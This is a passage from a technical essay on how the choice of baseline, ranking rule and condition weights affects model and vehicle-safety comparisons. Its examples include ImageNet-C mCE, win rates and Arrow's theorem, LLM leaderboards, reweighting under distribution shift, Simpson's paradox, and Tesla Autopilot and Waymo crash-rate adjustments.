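The mCE divides a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, so it ranks classifiers exactly as a weighted mean of their raw errors would, with more weight on the corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the brightened images and 92.3% of those with impulse noise (scattered specks of the wrong color), so one point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. Brightness has 9.1% of the total weight and impulse noise 5.6%, compared with 6.7% each in a plain mean.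 The combined weight of noise and blur falls from 46.7% to 42.7%, which slightly offsets the imbalance described in the last section.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain mean. This is reasonable for the seven networks in their main comparison, because the plain mean ranks them in the same order as the mCE once the raw errors are recovered by multiplying the ratios by AlexNet's errors. AlexNet did badly on every corruption, so no weight is more than about 1.6 times another.

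A baseline that does very well in some conditions can change which model ranks best. Suppose the hospital group divides the errors of X-ray systems A and B by those of its current software, which are 10 on the familiar scanner, 40 on the newer one and 80 on the bedside machine. A's score is (2/10 + 20/40 + 40/80)/3 = 0.40, and B's is (5/10 + 5/40 + 35/80)/3 = 0.35, so B leads. If the current software's error on the familiar scanner were 4 instead of 10, A would score 0.50 and B 0.60, and A would lead. A's and B's errors are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the software the group plans to replace.

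The familiar scanner's weight is 73% with the first baseline and 87% with the second. The top-ranked model changes when the old software's error on that scanner is about 6.9%. Small error rates are also hard to measure precisely. If the true error were 4% and the group tested the software on 100 images, they would count seven or more mistakes about one time in ten, and B would then win by chance.

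Under distribution shift, this kind of score tends to give more weight to familiar conditions, because a trained baseline usually has its lowest errors on data like its training data, and lower baseline errors produce higher weights. In the example, the second baseline happens to give weights of 87%, 9% and 4%, close to the real shares of use, but it could just as easily have given the familiar scanner far too much weight.

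Taking the geometric mean of the ratios (the cube root of their product when there are three) removes the baseline's influence on the ranking, because the baseline then divides every system's score by the same number. A's geometric mean error is 11.7 and B's is 9.6, so B ranks above A with any baseline. But halving an error counts the same whether it falls from 40 to 20 or from 0.4 to 0.2, and a single error of zero makes the whole score zero.

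Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a Relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. It measures how much a network deteriorates, and ResNet-50 scores 105.0, worse than AlexNet's 100. ResNet-50's average error rises by about 37 points, from 24% to 61%, and AlexNet's by about 35, from 43.5% to 79%. Yet ResNet-50 has the lower error on clean images and on all fifteen corruptions, so the Relative mCE is a bad guide to which network to install. It is useful for asking whether newer networks have become more robust or only more accurate, which is how the paper uses it.

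### Ranks and win rates

Ranks need no baseline. The evaluator orders the systems within each condition and averages their positions. A closely related score is the mean win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins when it meets every other system once in every condition. With m systems and no ties,

win rate = (m − mean rank) / (m − 1)

so the two scores always give the same order. So does the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a system one point for each rival it beats.

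All of these discard the size of the differences. In the invented results below, X beats Y narrowly in two conditions and loses badly in the third. Y has the lower mean error, 11.3 against 16.7, but X has the higher win rate, 2/3 against 1/3.

| System | Error, condition 1 | Error, condition 2 | Error, condition 3 | Win rate, X and Y only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 30 | **2/3** | 2/9 |
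| Y | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1/3 | **3/9** |
| V | 5 | 5 | 15 | – | 8/9 |
| W | 6 | 6 | 20 | – | 5/9 |

Now two more systems, V and W, join the test. Both beat X and Y in the first two conditions and fall between them in the third. Y now has a higher win rate than X, 3/9 to 2/9, although neither system's scores have changed. Y's lead in the third condition has grown from one place to three because V and W rank between Y and X, while X still leads by only one place in each of the other two. A win rate therefore gives a condition more weight in comparing two systems when many rivals score between them in that condition.

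On real leaderboards, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so it widened GPT-3.5's lead in the speed ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

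Ranks limit how much a system can gain from one condition, which makes a leaderboard harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for the model to rank first. On a suite of 24 difficult language tasks, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain mean. On MMLU, the medians were 44.5 and 16 subjects, respectively. But the calculation keeps the set of rival models fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who submits extra models to reorder the others.

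### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

The trouble with win rates is an instance of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to AI tests by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only the rankings on each task can meet all of these requirements:

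- No single task decides the overall order whatever the other tasks show.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.
- The method gives a complete ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rates fail the third requirement. In Zhang and Hardt's example, two of three models tie, and adding a fourth puts one of the tied models ahead of the other. The fourth model loses on every task to the one it puts ahead, so a model that cannot win can still change how others rank.

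The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw errors, because these use the sizes of the errors as well as the rankings. The mean errors of X and Y stay at 16.7 and 11.3 whichever other models are tested. But a point of error in one condition must be comparable with a point in another. If it isn't, the condition with the widest spread of scores can determine the result.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing benchmarks are. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they randomized some of the labels in each task. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, so it has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight. They then searched by computer for the amounts of randomization that would change the ranking most. When no task could have more than ten times the weight of another, the model that moved furthest moved by 18% to 71% of the length of the table,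 depending on the benchmark. On OpenLLM, a varied suite of six language tasks, a factor of two was enough to move one of 100 models by 45% of the table.

The benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models most differently were also the least stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the disagreement in rankings and the share of pairs that changed order. Part of this is unavoidable, because when tasks rank models similarly, one model dominates the other in more pairs. But Zhang and Hardt call reweighting an "irrelevant" change, and an evaluator who chose the weights for a reason may disagree. Their search also finds the worst case, and weights that people would actually choose may have a much smaller effect.

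For eleven leaderboards based on win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for models whose addition would change the order most. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved by 50% or more of the possible distance. However, seven of the eleven had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models and 50% was a move of only two places.

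### Other voting rules

Other voting rules might be less sensitive to newcomers than win rates are. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues compared several rules on the leaderboards of GLUE, with 30 systems, and its harder successor SuperGLUE, with 22. They started with two systems picked at random, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the systems already included. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

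| Rule | What earns a high rank | Changes, GLUE | Changes, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Coming first on many tasks | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Beating many rivals across the tasks | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | High places, worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Copeland | Beating more rivals by majority than one loses to | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Having no heavy defeat by any one rival | 2.9 | 1.1 |
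| Mean score | A high average | 0 | 0 |

Copeland and Minimax, which start by comparing systems in pairs, were the most stable voting rules, but Minimax and Plurality left many systems tied. The framework also includes Threshold, which favors the system with the fewest last places; Baldwin, which repeatedly removes the system with the lowest Borda score; and Condorcet, which produces a winner only if one system beats each of the others on more tasks than it loses.

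In GLUE, the human baseline (the score of people who took the same test) ranked 15th by mean score but second under the Plurality and Dowdall voting rules, because people had the top score on several tasks.

Rofin and colleagues recommend Threshold to users who want to avoid poor results on any task. It is weak for safety because it uses only each system's rank on each task. A system that comes last by a tenth of a point is penalized as much as one that comes last by 40 points, and a dangerously high error is not penalized if another system's error is higher.

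Voting rules don't remove the need for weights either, since someone must decide how many votes each task gets. On SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems could beat every other system in pairwise comparisons under some choice of task weights. The language model T5, for example, did so with all the weight split equally between two reading tests.

### When majority votes give a consistent ranking

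Comparing two models by majority vote always meets Arrow's third requirement, because the result depends only on those two models. But the results across several pairs can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues compared models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

Arrow's fourth requirement demands a ranking even for cases like this. Real results may be more orderly, and Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee a consistent majority ranking that meets the other requirements:

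- *Single-peaked rankings.* The models can stand in a line such that each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side.
- *Group-separable rankings.* Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every voter puts one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which.
- *Distance-restricted rankings.* Any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

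The first two also need an odd number of voters. The X-ray example meets the first when the systems are arranged in the order A, B, C. Their ranking is A, B, C on the familiar scanner; B, C, A on the newer one; and C, B, A on the bedside machine. The majority ranking is B, C, A, with no cycle.

A consistent ranking can still be the wrong one for the user. Model A ranks last here, although it would make the fewest mistakes in the hospitals as described. If the group weighted votes by share of use, the familiar scanner would have 90% of them and decide every comparison alone. A would then rank first, but it would also rank first if that scanner had only 51% of the votes, however badly A did on the other machines. Votes don't reflect the size of a lead, so a small lead in a common condition can outweigh a large deficit in a rare one.

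Gordienko and colleagues used different measures of performance on the same dataset as the voters. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the cases they examined on MMLU, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, nearly all of the rankings were single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% were, although 81% still gave a consistent majority ranking. On OpenML, a public collection of datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions. Forty had a consistent ranking anyway, and 21 more had one model that beat all the others.

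The guarantee therefore holds most often when the measures nearly agree, which is when the evaluator needs it least. How often it holds when the voters are test conditions under distribution shift is unknown, but anyone with the results can check directly. When the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, then choosing among them by whatever matters most for the application.

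### Which scale to use

Raw errors are the right choice when every condition involves the same task and a mistake is about equally harmful in each. The X-ray systems meet this description, as do most tests of one model under several kinds of shift. The evaluator can then set the weights openly, and the result doesn't depend on a baseline or on which other models were tested.

Relative errors make sense for measuring how much better a new system is than a particular existing one, or when proportional improvement matters. A report that uses them should give the baseline's error in every condition, so that readers can work out the weights. It can easily give the plain mean as well. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) gives both scores for ImageNet-C, and also notes that researchers had used slightly different versions of the test. Two papers' mCE values may therefore not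 be comparable even when both divide by AlexNet's errors.

Ranks are best kept for measures that have no sensible common scale, such as accuracy, speed and ease of interpretation. The evaluator should fix the list of competing systems in advance and recompute the ranking without some of them.

Current practice varies. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical representations, ranks models by Borda count. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of the software that lets language models act as agents, averages win rates over benchmarks with different scales. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a leaderboard for general language-model skills, replaced the mean win rate of earlier HELM leaderboards with a mean score. It covered 68 models by November 2025, according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), and under win rates each added model could have reordered the existing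 ones. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026.

Two recent papers report that the choice of average hardly changed their rankings. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, takes the plain mean of nine rescaled measures. Using the median instead gave a rank correlation of 0.974 across 13 models, so only one pair changed places. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean of three category scores, which penalizes a low score in any category. The arithmetic and geometric means ranked the 26 models in almost the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. However, a correlation that high mostly reflects pairs of models that are far apart, and a model that moves three places could still go from fourth to first.

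## Weighting conditions equally or by how often they occur

Once the errors are on a suitable scale, the evaluator still has to decide how much each condition counts. Weighting conditions by how often they occur is ambiguous, because a condition has three different frequencies that people often confuse:

- its share of the training data
- its share of the test set
- its share of the cases the system will meet in use

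A condition's share of the training data affects its error rate, since a system usually makes fewer mistakes on the kinds of cases it saw most often. Its share of the test data sets its weight in a pooled score. Its share of cases in actual use determines how many mistakes people will encounter, and a pooled score predicts that number only if the test share matches the share in use.

In the X-ray example, all the training images came from the familiar scanner, which will supply 90% of the images in use. Suppose the test set has 500 images from that scanner, 100 from the newer one and 400 from the bedside machine. The bedside machine then gets 40% of the weight only because intensive care staff had already labeled many of its images. B has the lower pooled error, 17% to A's 19%, but in use A would have the lower error, 4.2% to B's 5.6%.

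Developers often test on a random part of the dataset they train on, so each condition makes up about the same share of the test set as of the training set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that a test estimate is meaningful only when the test cases reasonably represent those in deployment. If conditions occur in different proportions in deployment, repeating the random split makes the estimate steadier, but it still measures performance on the training mix.

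Counting rows in a data file can also distort the shares. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases if the goal is to predict performance on new people. A person with twice as many segments as another also counts twice as much in the pooled score.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of how often driving models' written reasoning matches the car's action. At ten records a second, a 10-second wait at a red light produces 100 records and 2 seconds of cruising produces 20, so waiting would make up 83% of a pooled score. The benchmark instead gives every meter of road equal weight. At the top speed of about 8.5 meters a second, the cruising covers 17 meters, and the wait falls to about 6% of the total. Hours and miles are both reasonable units of use, but the evaluator has to pick one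 before calculating each condition's share.

### Why the two averages differ

Suppose there are K conditions with errors e₁ to e_K and shares of use w₁ to w_K. Let ē be the plain mean of the errors. The frequency-weighted error minus the equal-weighted error is

Σwₖeₖ − ē = Σ(wₖ − 1/K)eₖ

The differences wₖ − 1/K add up to zero, so subtracting ē from every error leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ(wₖ − 1/K)eₖ = Σ(wₖ − 1/K)(eₖ − ē) = K × Cov(w, e)

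The last step uses the definition of covariance as the mean, over the K conditions, of the product of the weight's and the error's deviations from their means. The mean weight is 1/K. The covariance is negative when a system makes fewer errors in common conditions than in rare ones, so frequency weighting gives systems tuned to common conditions a lower error than equal weighting does. The frequency-weighted error is 16.5 points below the equal-weighted error for A and 9.4 points below it for B.

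If the weights match each machine's share of use, A's 4.2% is the correct average error for the hospital group. It is misleading only if someone reads it as A's error on every machine or expects it to hold after the mix of machines changes.

The identity also applies to rankings if e is A's error minus B's in each condition. Under equal weighting, A's error is 5.7 points higher than B's. Use-frequency weights lower this difference by 7.1 points, which puts A ahead by 1.4. A change in weights reverses a ranking only if the gap between the systems varies across conditions, the weight moves toward conditions where the trailing system does relatively better, and the resulting shift is larger than the original gap.

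### Two benchmarks with different results

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models trained mostly on DNA sequences, using 100 tasks in 13 categories. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Thirty tasks concern chemical changes to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, and 22 concern promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. These two categories have 52% of the weight if every task counts equally, but only 15% if every category does.

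The two rankings have a correlation of 0.988, which with 40 models means that a model typically moves about two places. The same five models rank highest in both, though two of them swap positions, and the average score changes by only 0.009.

A few models are much more sensitive to the weighting. Weighting categories equally lowers the score of Evo-1-131K by 0.044, about five times the average change. That model was trained on the DNA of prokaryotes (bacteria and similar organisms), while 12 of the 13 categories mainly concern eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. The next largest drops are 0.028 for Caduceus-PS-131K and 0.024 for PlantCaduceus, which was trained on plant genomes. Ledneva and colleagues attribute these shifts to out-of-domain or specialized models performing unevenly across categories.

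However, out-of-domain training data alone does not guarantee a large change in score. DNABERT-S was trained on microbial genomes, and its score changes by only 0.008. Caduceus-PS-131K was trained on human DNA, which is hardly out-of-domain for this benchmark. This is consistent with the identity, in which the size of the shift depends on how a system's errors vary with the weights, regardless of its training data.

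*Dual Exam* (2026) reports a larger change in ranking. It tests ten AI agents on 1,088 items in four domains: physical tasks such as navigation, digital tasks such as using apps, social tasks such as negotiation, and scientific work. The main index weights every item equally. A second calculation gives each domain a quarter of the weight and still weights items equally within each domain. The table shows the top six agents by the main index. Higher scores are better, and the domain scores are calculated from the published category results.

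| Model | Physical (48% of items) | Digital (23%) | Social (18%) | Scientific (10%) | Equal weight per item | Equal weight per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 34.6 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 50.6 | **31.3 (1st)** | **32.5 (1st)** |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 23.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 20.7 (2nd) | 22.7 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.2 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 20.1 (3rd) | 20.8 (5th) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23.3 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 20.0 (4th) | 19.7 (6th) |
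| Kimi K3 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 19.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 (5th) | 21.5 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.9 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 18.3 (6th) | 23.2 (2nd) |

Weighting each domain equally moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth to second. It is the weakest of the six models on physical tasks, which make up nearly half of the items, and second only to GPT 6 Astra on scientific tasks, which make up a tenth. Its score rises by 4.8 points, compared with 2.0 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Second and sixth place were only 2.4 points apart, so the difference in gains was enough to reorder them.

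GPT 6 Astra stays first because it began more than ten points ahead and scores best in three domains. It would keep the lead as long as social tasks received less than about 60% of the total weight.

*Dual Exam*'s ranking moved more than GENEB's, even though its weights changed less. Going from equal weight per task to equal weight per category in GENEB shifts 37% of the total weight between categories. The change in *Dual Exam* shifts only 23% between domains, yet the correlation between its two rankings is 0.83. The models' relative strengths and the gaps between their scores matter more than the size of the weight change. In GENEB, larger models tend to do better in all 13 categories (though the trend is weak in two of them), and with so many categories, a model's gains and losses partly cancel. Still, the model that wins most often comes first on just 20 of the 100 tasks. *Dual Exam*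 has only four domains, its models have sharply different strengths, and several of them are nearly tied.

DeepSeek's second place also depends heavily on one category, managing water, soil and climate resources. It scores 43.9 there, while no other model exceeds 12.9. The category's 56 items are built from only 11 templates. If DeepSeek had scored 10.9 there, as GPT 5.6 Sol did, it would have roughly tied for fourth under equal domain weights. *Dual Exam* cautions that these changes in rank do not establish statistically significant differences.

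Neither of these benchmarks weights tasks by how often people need them. In *Dual Exam*, physical tasks get 48% of the weight because they make up 48% of the test set, and equal weighting changes that to a quarter. In GENEB, both overall averages give most of their weight to tasks that a virologist choosing a model may never need. GenomeOcean-4B leads on virus tasks with 0.697, and only its smaller version comes close. The overall leader, GENERator-Eukaryote-3B, is not among the top three on those tasks.

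### Reweighting to an expected mix

An evaluator who knows the expected mix of conditions can reweight the test cases to match it. If condition k makes up a share pₖ of the test set and a share wₖ of future use, each of its test cases gets the weight wₖ/pₖ. In the test set with 500, 100 and 400 X-rays, the weights are 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for the familiar scanner, 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 for the newer one and 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 for the bedside machine. The reweighted errors are again 4.2% for A and 5.6% for B.

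The expected mix of conditions can come from records of past use, such as a hospital's scan counts or a sample of chatbot conversations. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that is absent from the test set, because no error was measured for it. Reweighting also assumes that each system's error within a condition will be the same in use as in the test.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show what happens when that assumption fails. They tried to estimate how accurately a model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will stop subscribing. The outcomes for new customers were not yet known, so they reweighted older customers with known outcomes to estimate the model's accuracy on the new ones. They measured accuracy by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures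 that were correct with the share of actual departures that the model predicted.

First, the researchers increased the number of customers who rarely used the service. Reweighting estimated the score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming that nothing had changed. Then they simulated a fault in the data system that set the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero. Reweighting did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09.

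In the second case, many customers recorded as inactive were still using the service. Reweighting increased the influence of earlier customers who really had been inactive and were much more likely to leave. The mix of recorded activity looked the same as it would after a real change in behavior, so it could not be used alone to choose a method. With both changes together, reweighting had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change. For the hospital group, a scanner that has gone out of calibration would cause the same problem, because its old error rate would no longer apply even if its share of images were known exactly.

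Reweighting is also noisy if a heavily weighted condition has few test cases. For independent cases, with errors written as fractions, the standard error of a weighted score is

√(Σ wₖ² eₖ(1 − eₖ)/nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of test cases in condition k. Suppose the hospital group has only 100 images from the familiar scanner and 450 from each of the other machines. A's reweighted error is still 4.2%, but with a standard error of 1.3 points. Nearly all of that comes from the 100 familiar images, which carry 90% of the weight. A's lead over B is 1.4 points, and even if B also misread every image that A misread on the familiar scanner, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.5 points. The group could not be confident that A was better.

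If the 1,000 images followed the expected mix instead (900, 80 and 20), the standard error of the lead could be as low as 0.6 points. The same test set would be a bad choice for equal weighting, since 20 images from the bedside machine would determine a third of the score. It therefore helps to choose the weights before collecting the test data.

### When systems face different mixes

So far, every system has been tested on the same conditions in the same proportions. If the proportions differ between systems, one system can do at least as well as another in every condition and still have a higher overall error, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

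System B from the first section, with errors of 5%, 5% and 35% on the three machines, dominates system D, with errors of 6%, 5% and 36%. But suppose an emergency hospital tests B on equal numbers of images from the familiar scanner and the bedside machine, while a clinic tests D on 90% familiar-scanner images and 10% bedside images. B's overall error is then 20% and D's is 9%, so D appears to be the better system, with less than half the error.

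The difference between the two overall scores has two parts. If p and q are the mixes on which B and D were tested, and b and d are their errors,

Σpₖbₖ − Σqₖdₖ = Σpₖ(bₖ − dₖ) + Σ(pₖ − qₖ)dₖ

The first part is the difference between the two systems' scores on B's mix, which is −1 point, in B's favor. The second part is the effect of the different mixes, which is +12 points. Using the same weights for both systems removes the second part.

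### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads it drives on

Crash statistics have this problem because nobody assigns cars to roads at random. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for driving with Autopilot, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises, and for manual driving with only active safety features such as emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

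A study of 28 vehicles, mostly Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, which Goodall treated as freeways. A national study of about 3,500 drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways. Tesla did not publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall assumed that this ratio held for its cars.

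If f is the freeway crash rate with Autopilot, the overall rate is 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f. In the first quarter of 2021, the overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, so f was about 22.3. Reweighting to the national study's mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads raises the overall rate to 38.6. The manual rate hardly changes, because manual driving was already close to the national mix. The table shows that quarter and the two quarters in which the order reversed, in crashes per 100 million miles.

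| Quarter | Autopilot, reported | Manual, reported | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2019 | **30.6** | 45.7 | 49.4 | **46.3** |
| October–December 2019 | **32.6** | 47.6 | 52.6 | **48.3** |
| January–March 2021 | **23.9** | 48.8 | **38.6** | 49.5 |

Averaged over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%. If the assumed ratio is right, the two reversals are cases of Simpson's paradox. For the end of 2019, the ratio implies about 30 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 28 without it on freeways, and about 61 with it and 56 without it on other roads. Autopilot would have had a higher crash rate on both kinds of road but a much lower rate overall.

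The 10% advantage depends heavily on the ratio of crash risk on other roads to that on freeways. If the ratio were 2.3, Autopilot's average advantage would disappear. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and Goodall chose the national study's combined "severe" and "police-reportable" crashes as the closest match. With severe crashes alone, the ratio would be 1.83 and the advantage about 15%. With airbag crashes alone, other roads would be slightly safer than freeways and the advantage would be about 47%. But the national study had only about nine such crashes, far too few for a reliable estimate. Using the same ratio for driving with and without Autopilot also assumes that Autopilot doesn't help on one type of road and hurt on the other.

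Goodall also adjusted for driver age. A survey found that 0.7% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and the youngest drivers have the highest crash rates. Reweighting to the national age mix raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Goodall had no separate age data for driving with and without Autopilot, so the adjustment raised both rates equally and matters only for comparing Teslas with other cars. These figures describe Autopilot as it was several years ago.

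### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs a taxi service without human drivers, has the opposite problem, because its cars do much of their driving in risky places and at risky times. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them at Waymo, adjusted the human crash rate to match. They divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and averaged these rates with Waymo's miles as the weights:

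adjusted human rate = Σ(Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles

In San Francisco, this raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, a 38% increase. The increase was 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. For fatal crashes in San Francisco, the estimated increase was 10%, but there were so few of these crashes that the 90% interval ran from a 12% decrease to a 34% increase.

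Time of day had a smaller effect. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles were between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Weighting human miles to match Waymo's hours, without adjusting for place, raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. Giving the five time windows equal weight would have raised it by about 3%.

Goodall adjusted both crash rates to a national mix of driving, but Chen and colleagues adjusted only the human rate, to match Waymo's mix. One practical reason to adjust only the human rate is that Waymo's 5.9 million miles in San Francisco would have produced about 48 crashes at that adjusted rate, too few for a reliable crash rate in each map cell. The result describes the driving that Waymo actually does, and is weak evidence of what would happen if its cars replaced all human driving. This method also gives each company its own benchmark,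 so two robotaxi companies with the same percentage reduction in crashes may not be equally safe on the same streets.

The correct weights can change as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes, so the human crash rate weighted to match where Waymo drove was below the city average. A comparison with the unweighted city average would have favored Waymo at first and human drivers later, after the service reached the busier northeast.

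Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later adjusted the human benchmark to match where and when Waymo drove 127 million miles. Human drivers with that mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the type of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than the adjusted benchmark, and would have been roughly 70 to 75% lower without the adjustment. For injury and airbag crashes, Waymo had a significantly lower rate in every time window, so reweighting the windows could not put human drivers ahead. For serious injuries, the difference was significant in only some windows.

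The adjustment therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than its direction, though it can be large for other comparisons. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. A single national rate would be about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

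The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

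The plain mean of the four city results is a reduction of about 45%, well below the overall 68%, because it gives Austin's few miles a quarter of the weight. The overall figure may not fit Waymo's present mix either. By March 2026, the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 31% of the miles Waymo had driven in the four areas. Weighting the city results by those miles gives a reduction of about 56%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the city results have not changed and weights them by miles instead of expected human crashes, which would be more accurate.

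Differences also remain within each city. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. The article also describes as unexpected that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. But Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do, so a larger share of its crashes would happen in the dark even if darkness did not affect its crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that if one type of crash declines by more than crashes overall, its share falls. By the same arithmetic, a type that declines by less than crashes overall makes up a larger share, even though it has become less frequent.

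### The case for each weighting

Weighting conditions by how often they occur is the right way to predict how many mistakes a system will make, provided the evaluator knows the future mix of conditions and each system's error rate within a condition stays the same. Choosing a system this way also assumes that a mistake is equally harmful in every condition. The hospital group can probably predict next year's mix, since it knows how many machines it has and how often staff use them. A company entering a new city may only be able to guess the mix.

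Equal weighting makes sense when an evaluator has no reason to expect any of the K conditions to be more common than another. The expected share of each is then 1/K, and the expected error in use is the plain mean of the errors on the K conditions. Equal weighting also suits questions about breadth, such as whether a genomic model is useful across many areas of biology, and cases where a developer owes every group of users the same quality of service, however small the group. It assumes that the list of conditions is sensible and that every condition has enough test cases. Evaluators can try many random weightings to see how much a ranking depends on the weights.

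If the test cases are not a representative sample of use, the pooled score's main advantage is that it is usually less noisy, because no small group of test cases gets a large weight. That is a weak reason to rank models by it, since the weight of each condition depends on how many cases of it the archive happens to contain.

An evaluator who is unsure about the future mix can also combine the two sets of weights. Suppose the hospital group gives a share t to the equal weights and the rest to the use-frequency weights. A leads by 1.4 points under the use-frequency weights and trails by 5.7 under the equal weights, so A and B tie when 1.4(1 − t) = 5.7t, or t ≈ 0.20. If the group is 90% confident in its scan counts and otherwise has no idea what the mix will be, t is 0.10 and it should choose A. At 70% confidence, t is 0.30 and it should choose B.

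## Squaring the errors or scoring by the worst condition

After setting the weights, the evaluator still has to choose how to penalize errors. This choice determines how far small errors in some conditions can offset a large error in another. In a weighted mean, a one-point decrease in weighted error in one condition offsets a one-point increase in another. Squaring the errors means that larger decreases elsewhere are needed to offset a large error, and under a worst-condition score no decrease elsewhere can offset it.

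### The mean and the spread

Take K equally weighted conditions with mean error ē, and let s² be the variance, the average squared distance of the errors from ē. Then

(e₁² + … + e_K²)/K = ē² + s²

Each error can be written as ē + dₖ, where ē is the mean error and the deviations dₖ add up to zero. Its square is ē² + 2ēdₖ + dₖ². When the squares are averaged over the conditions, the middle terms cancel, which leaves ē² plus the average of the dₖ², and that average is the variance. The same identity holds for unequal weights if the mean and variance are weighted too.

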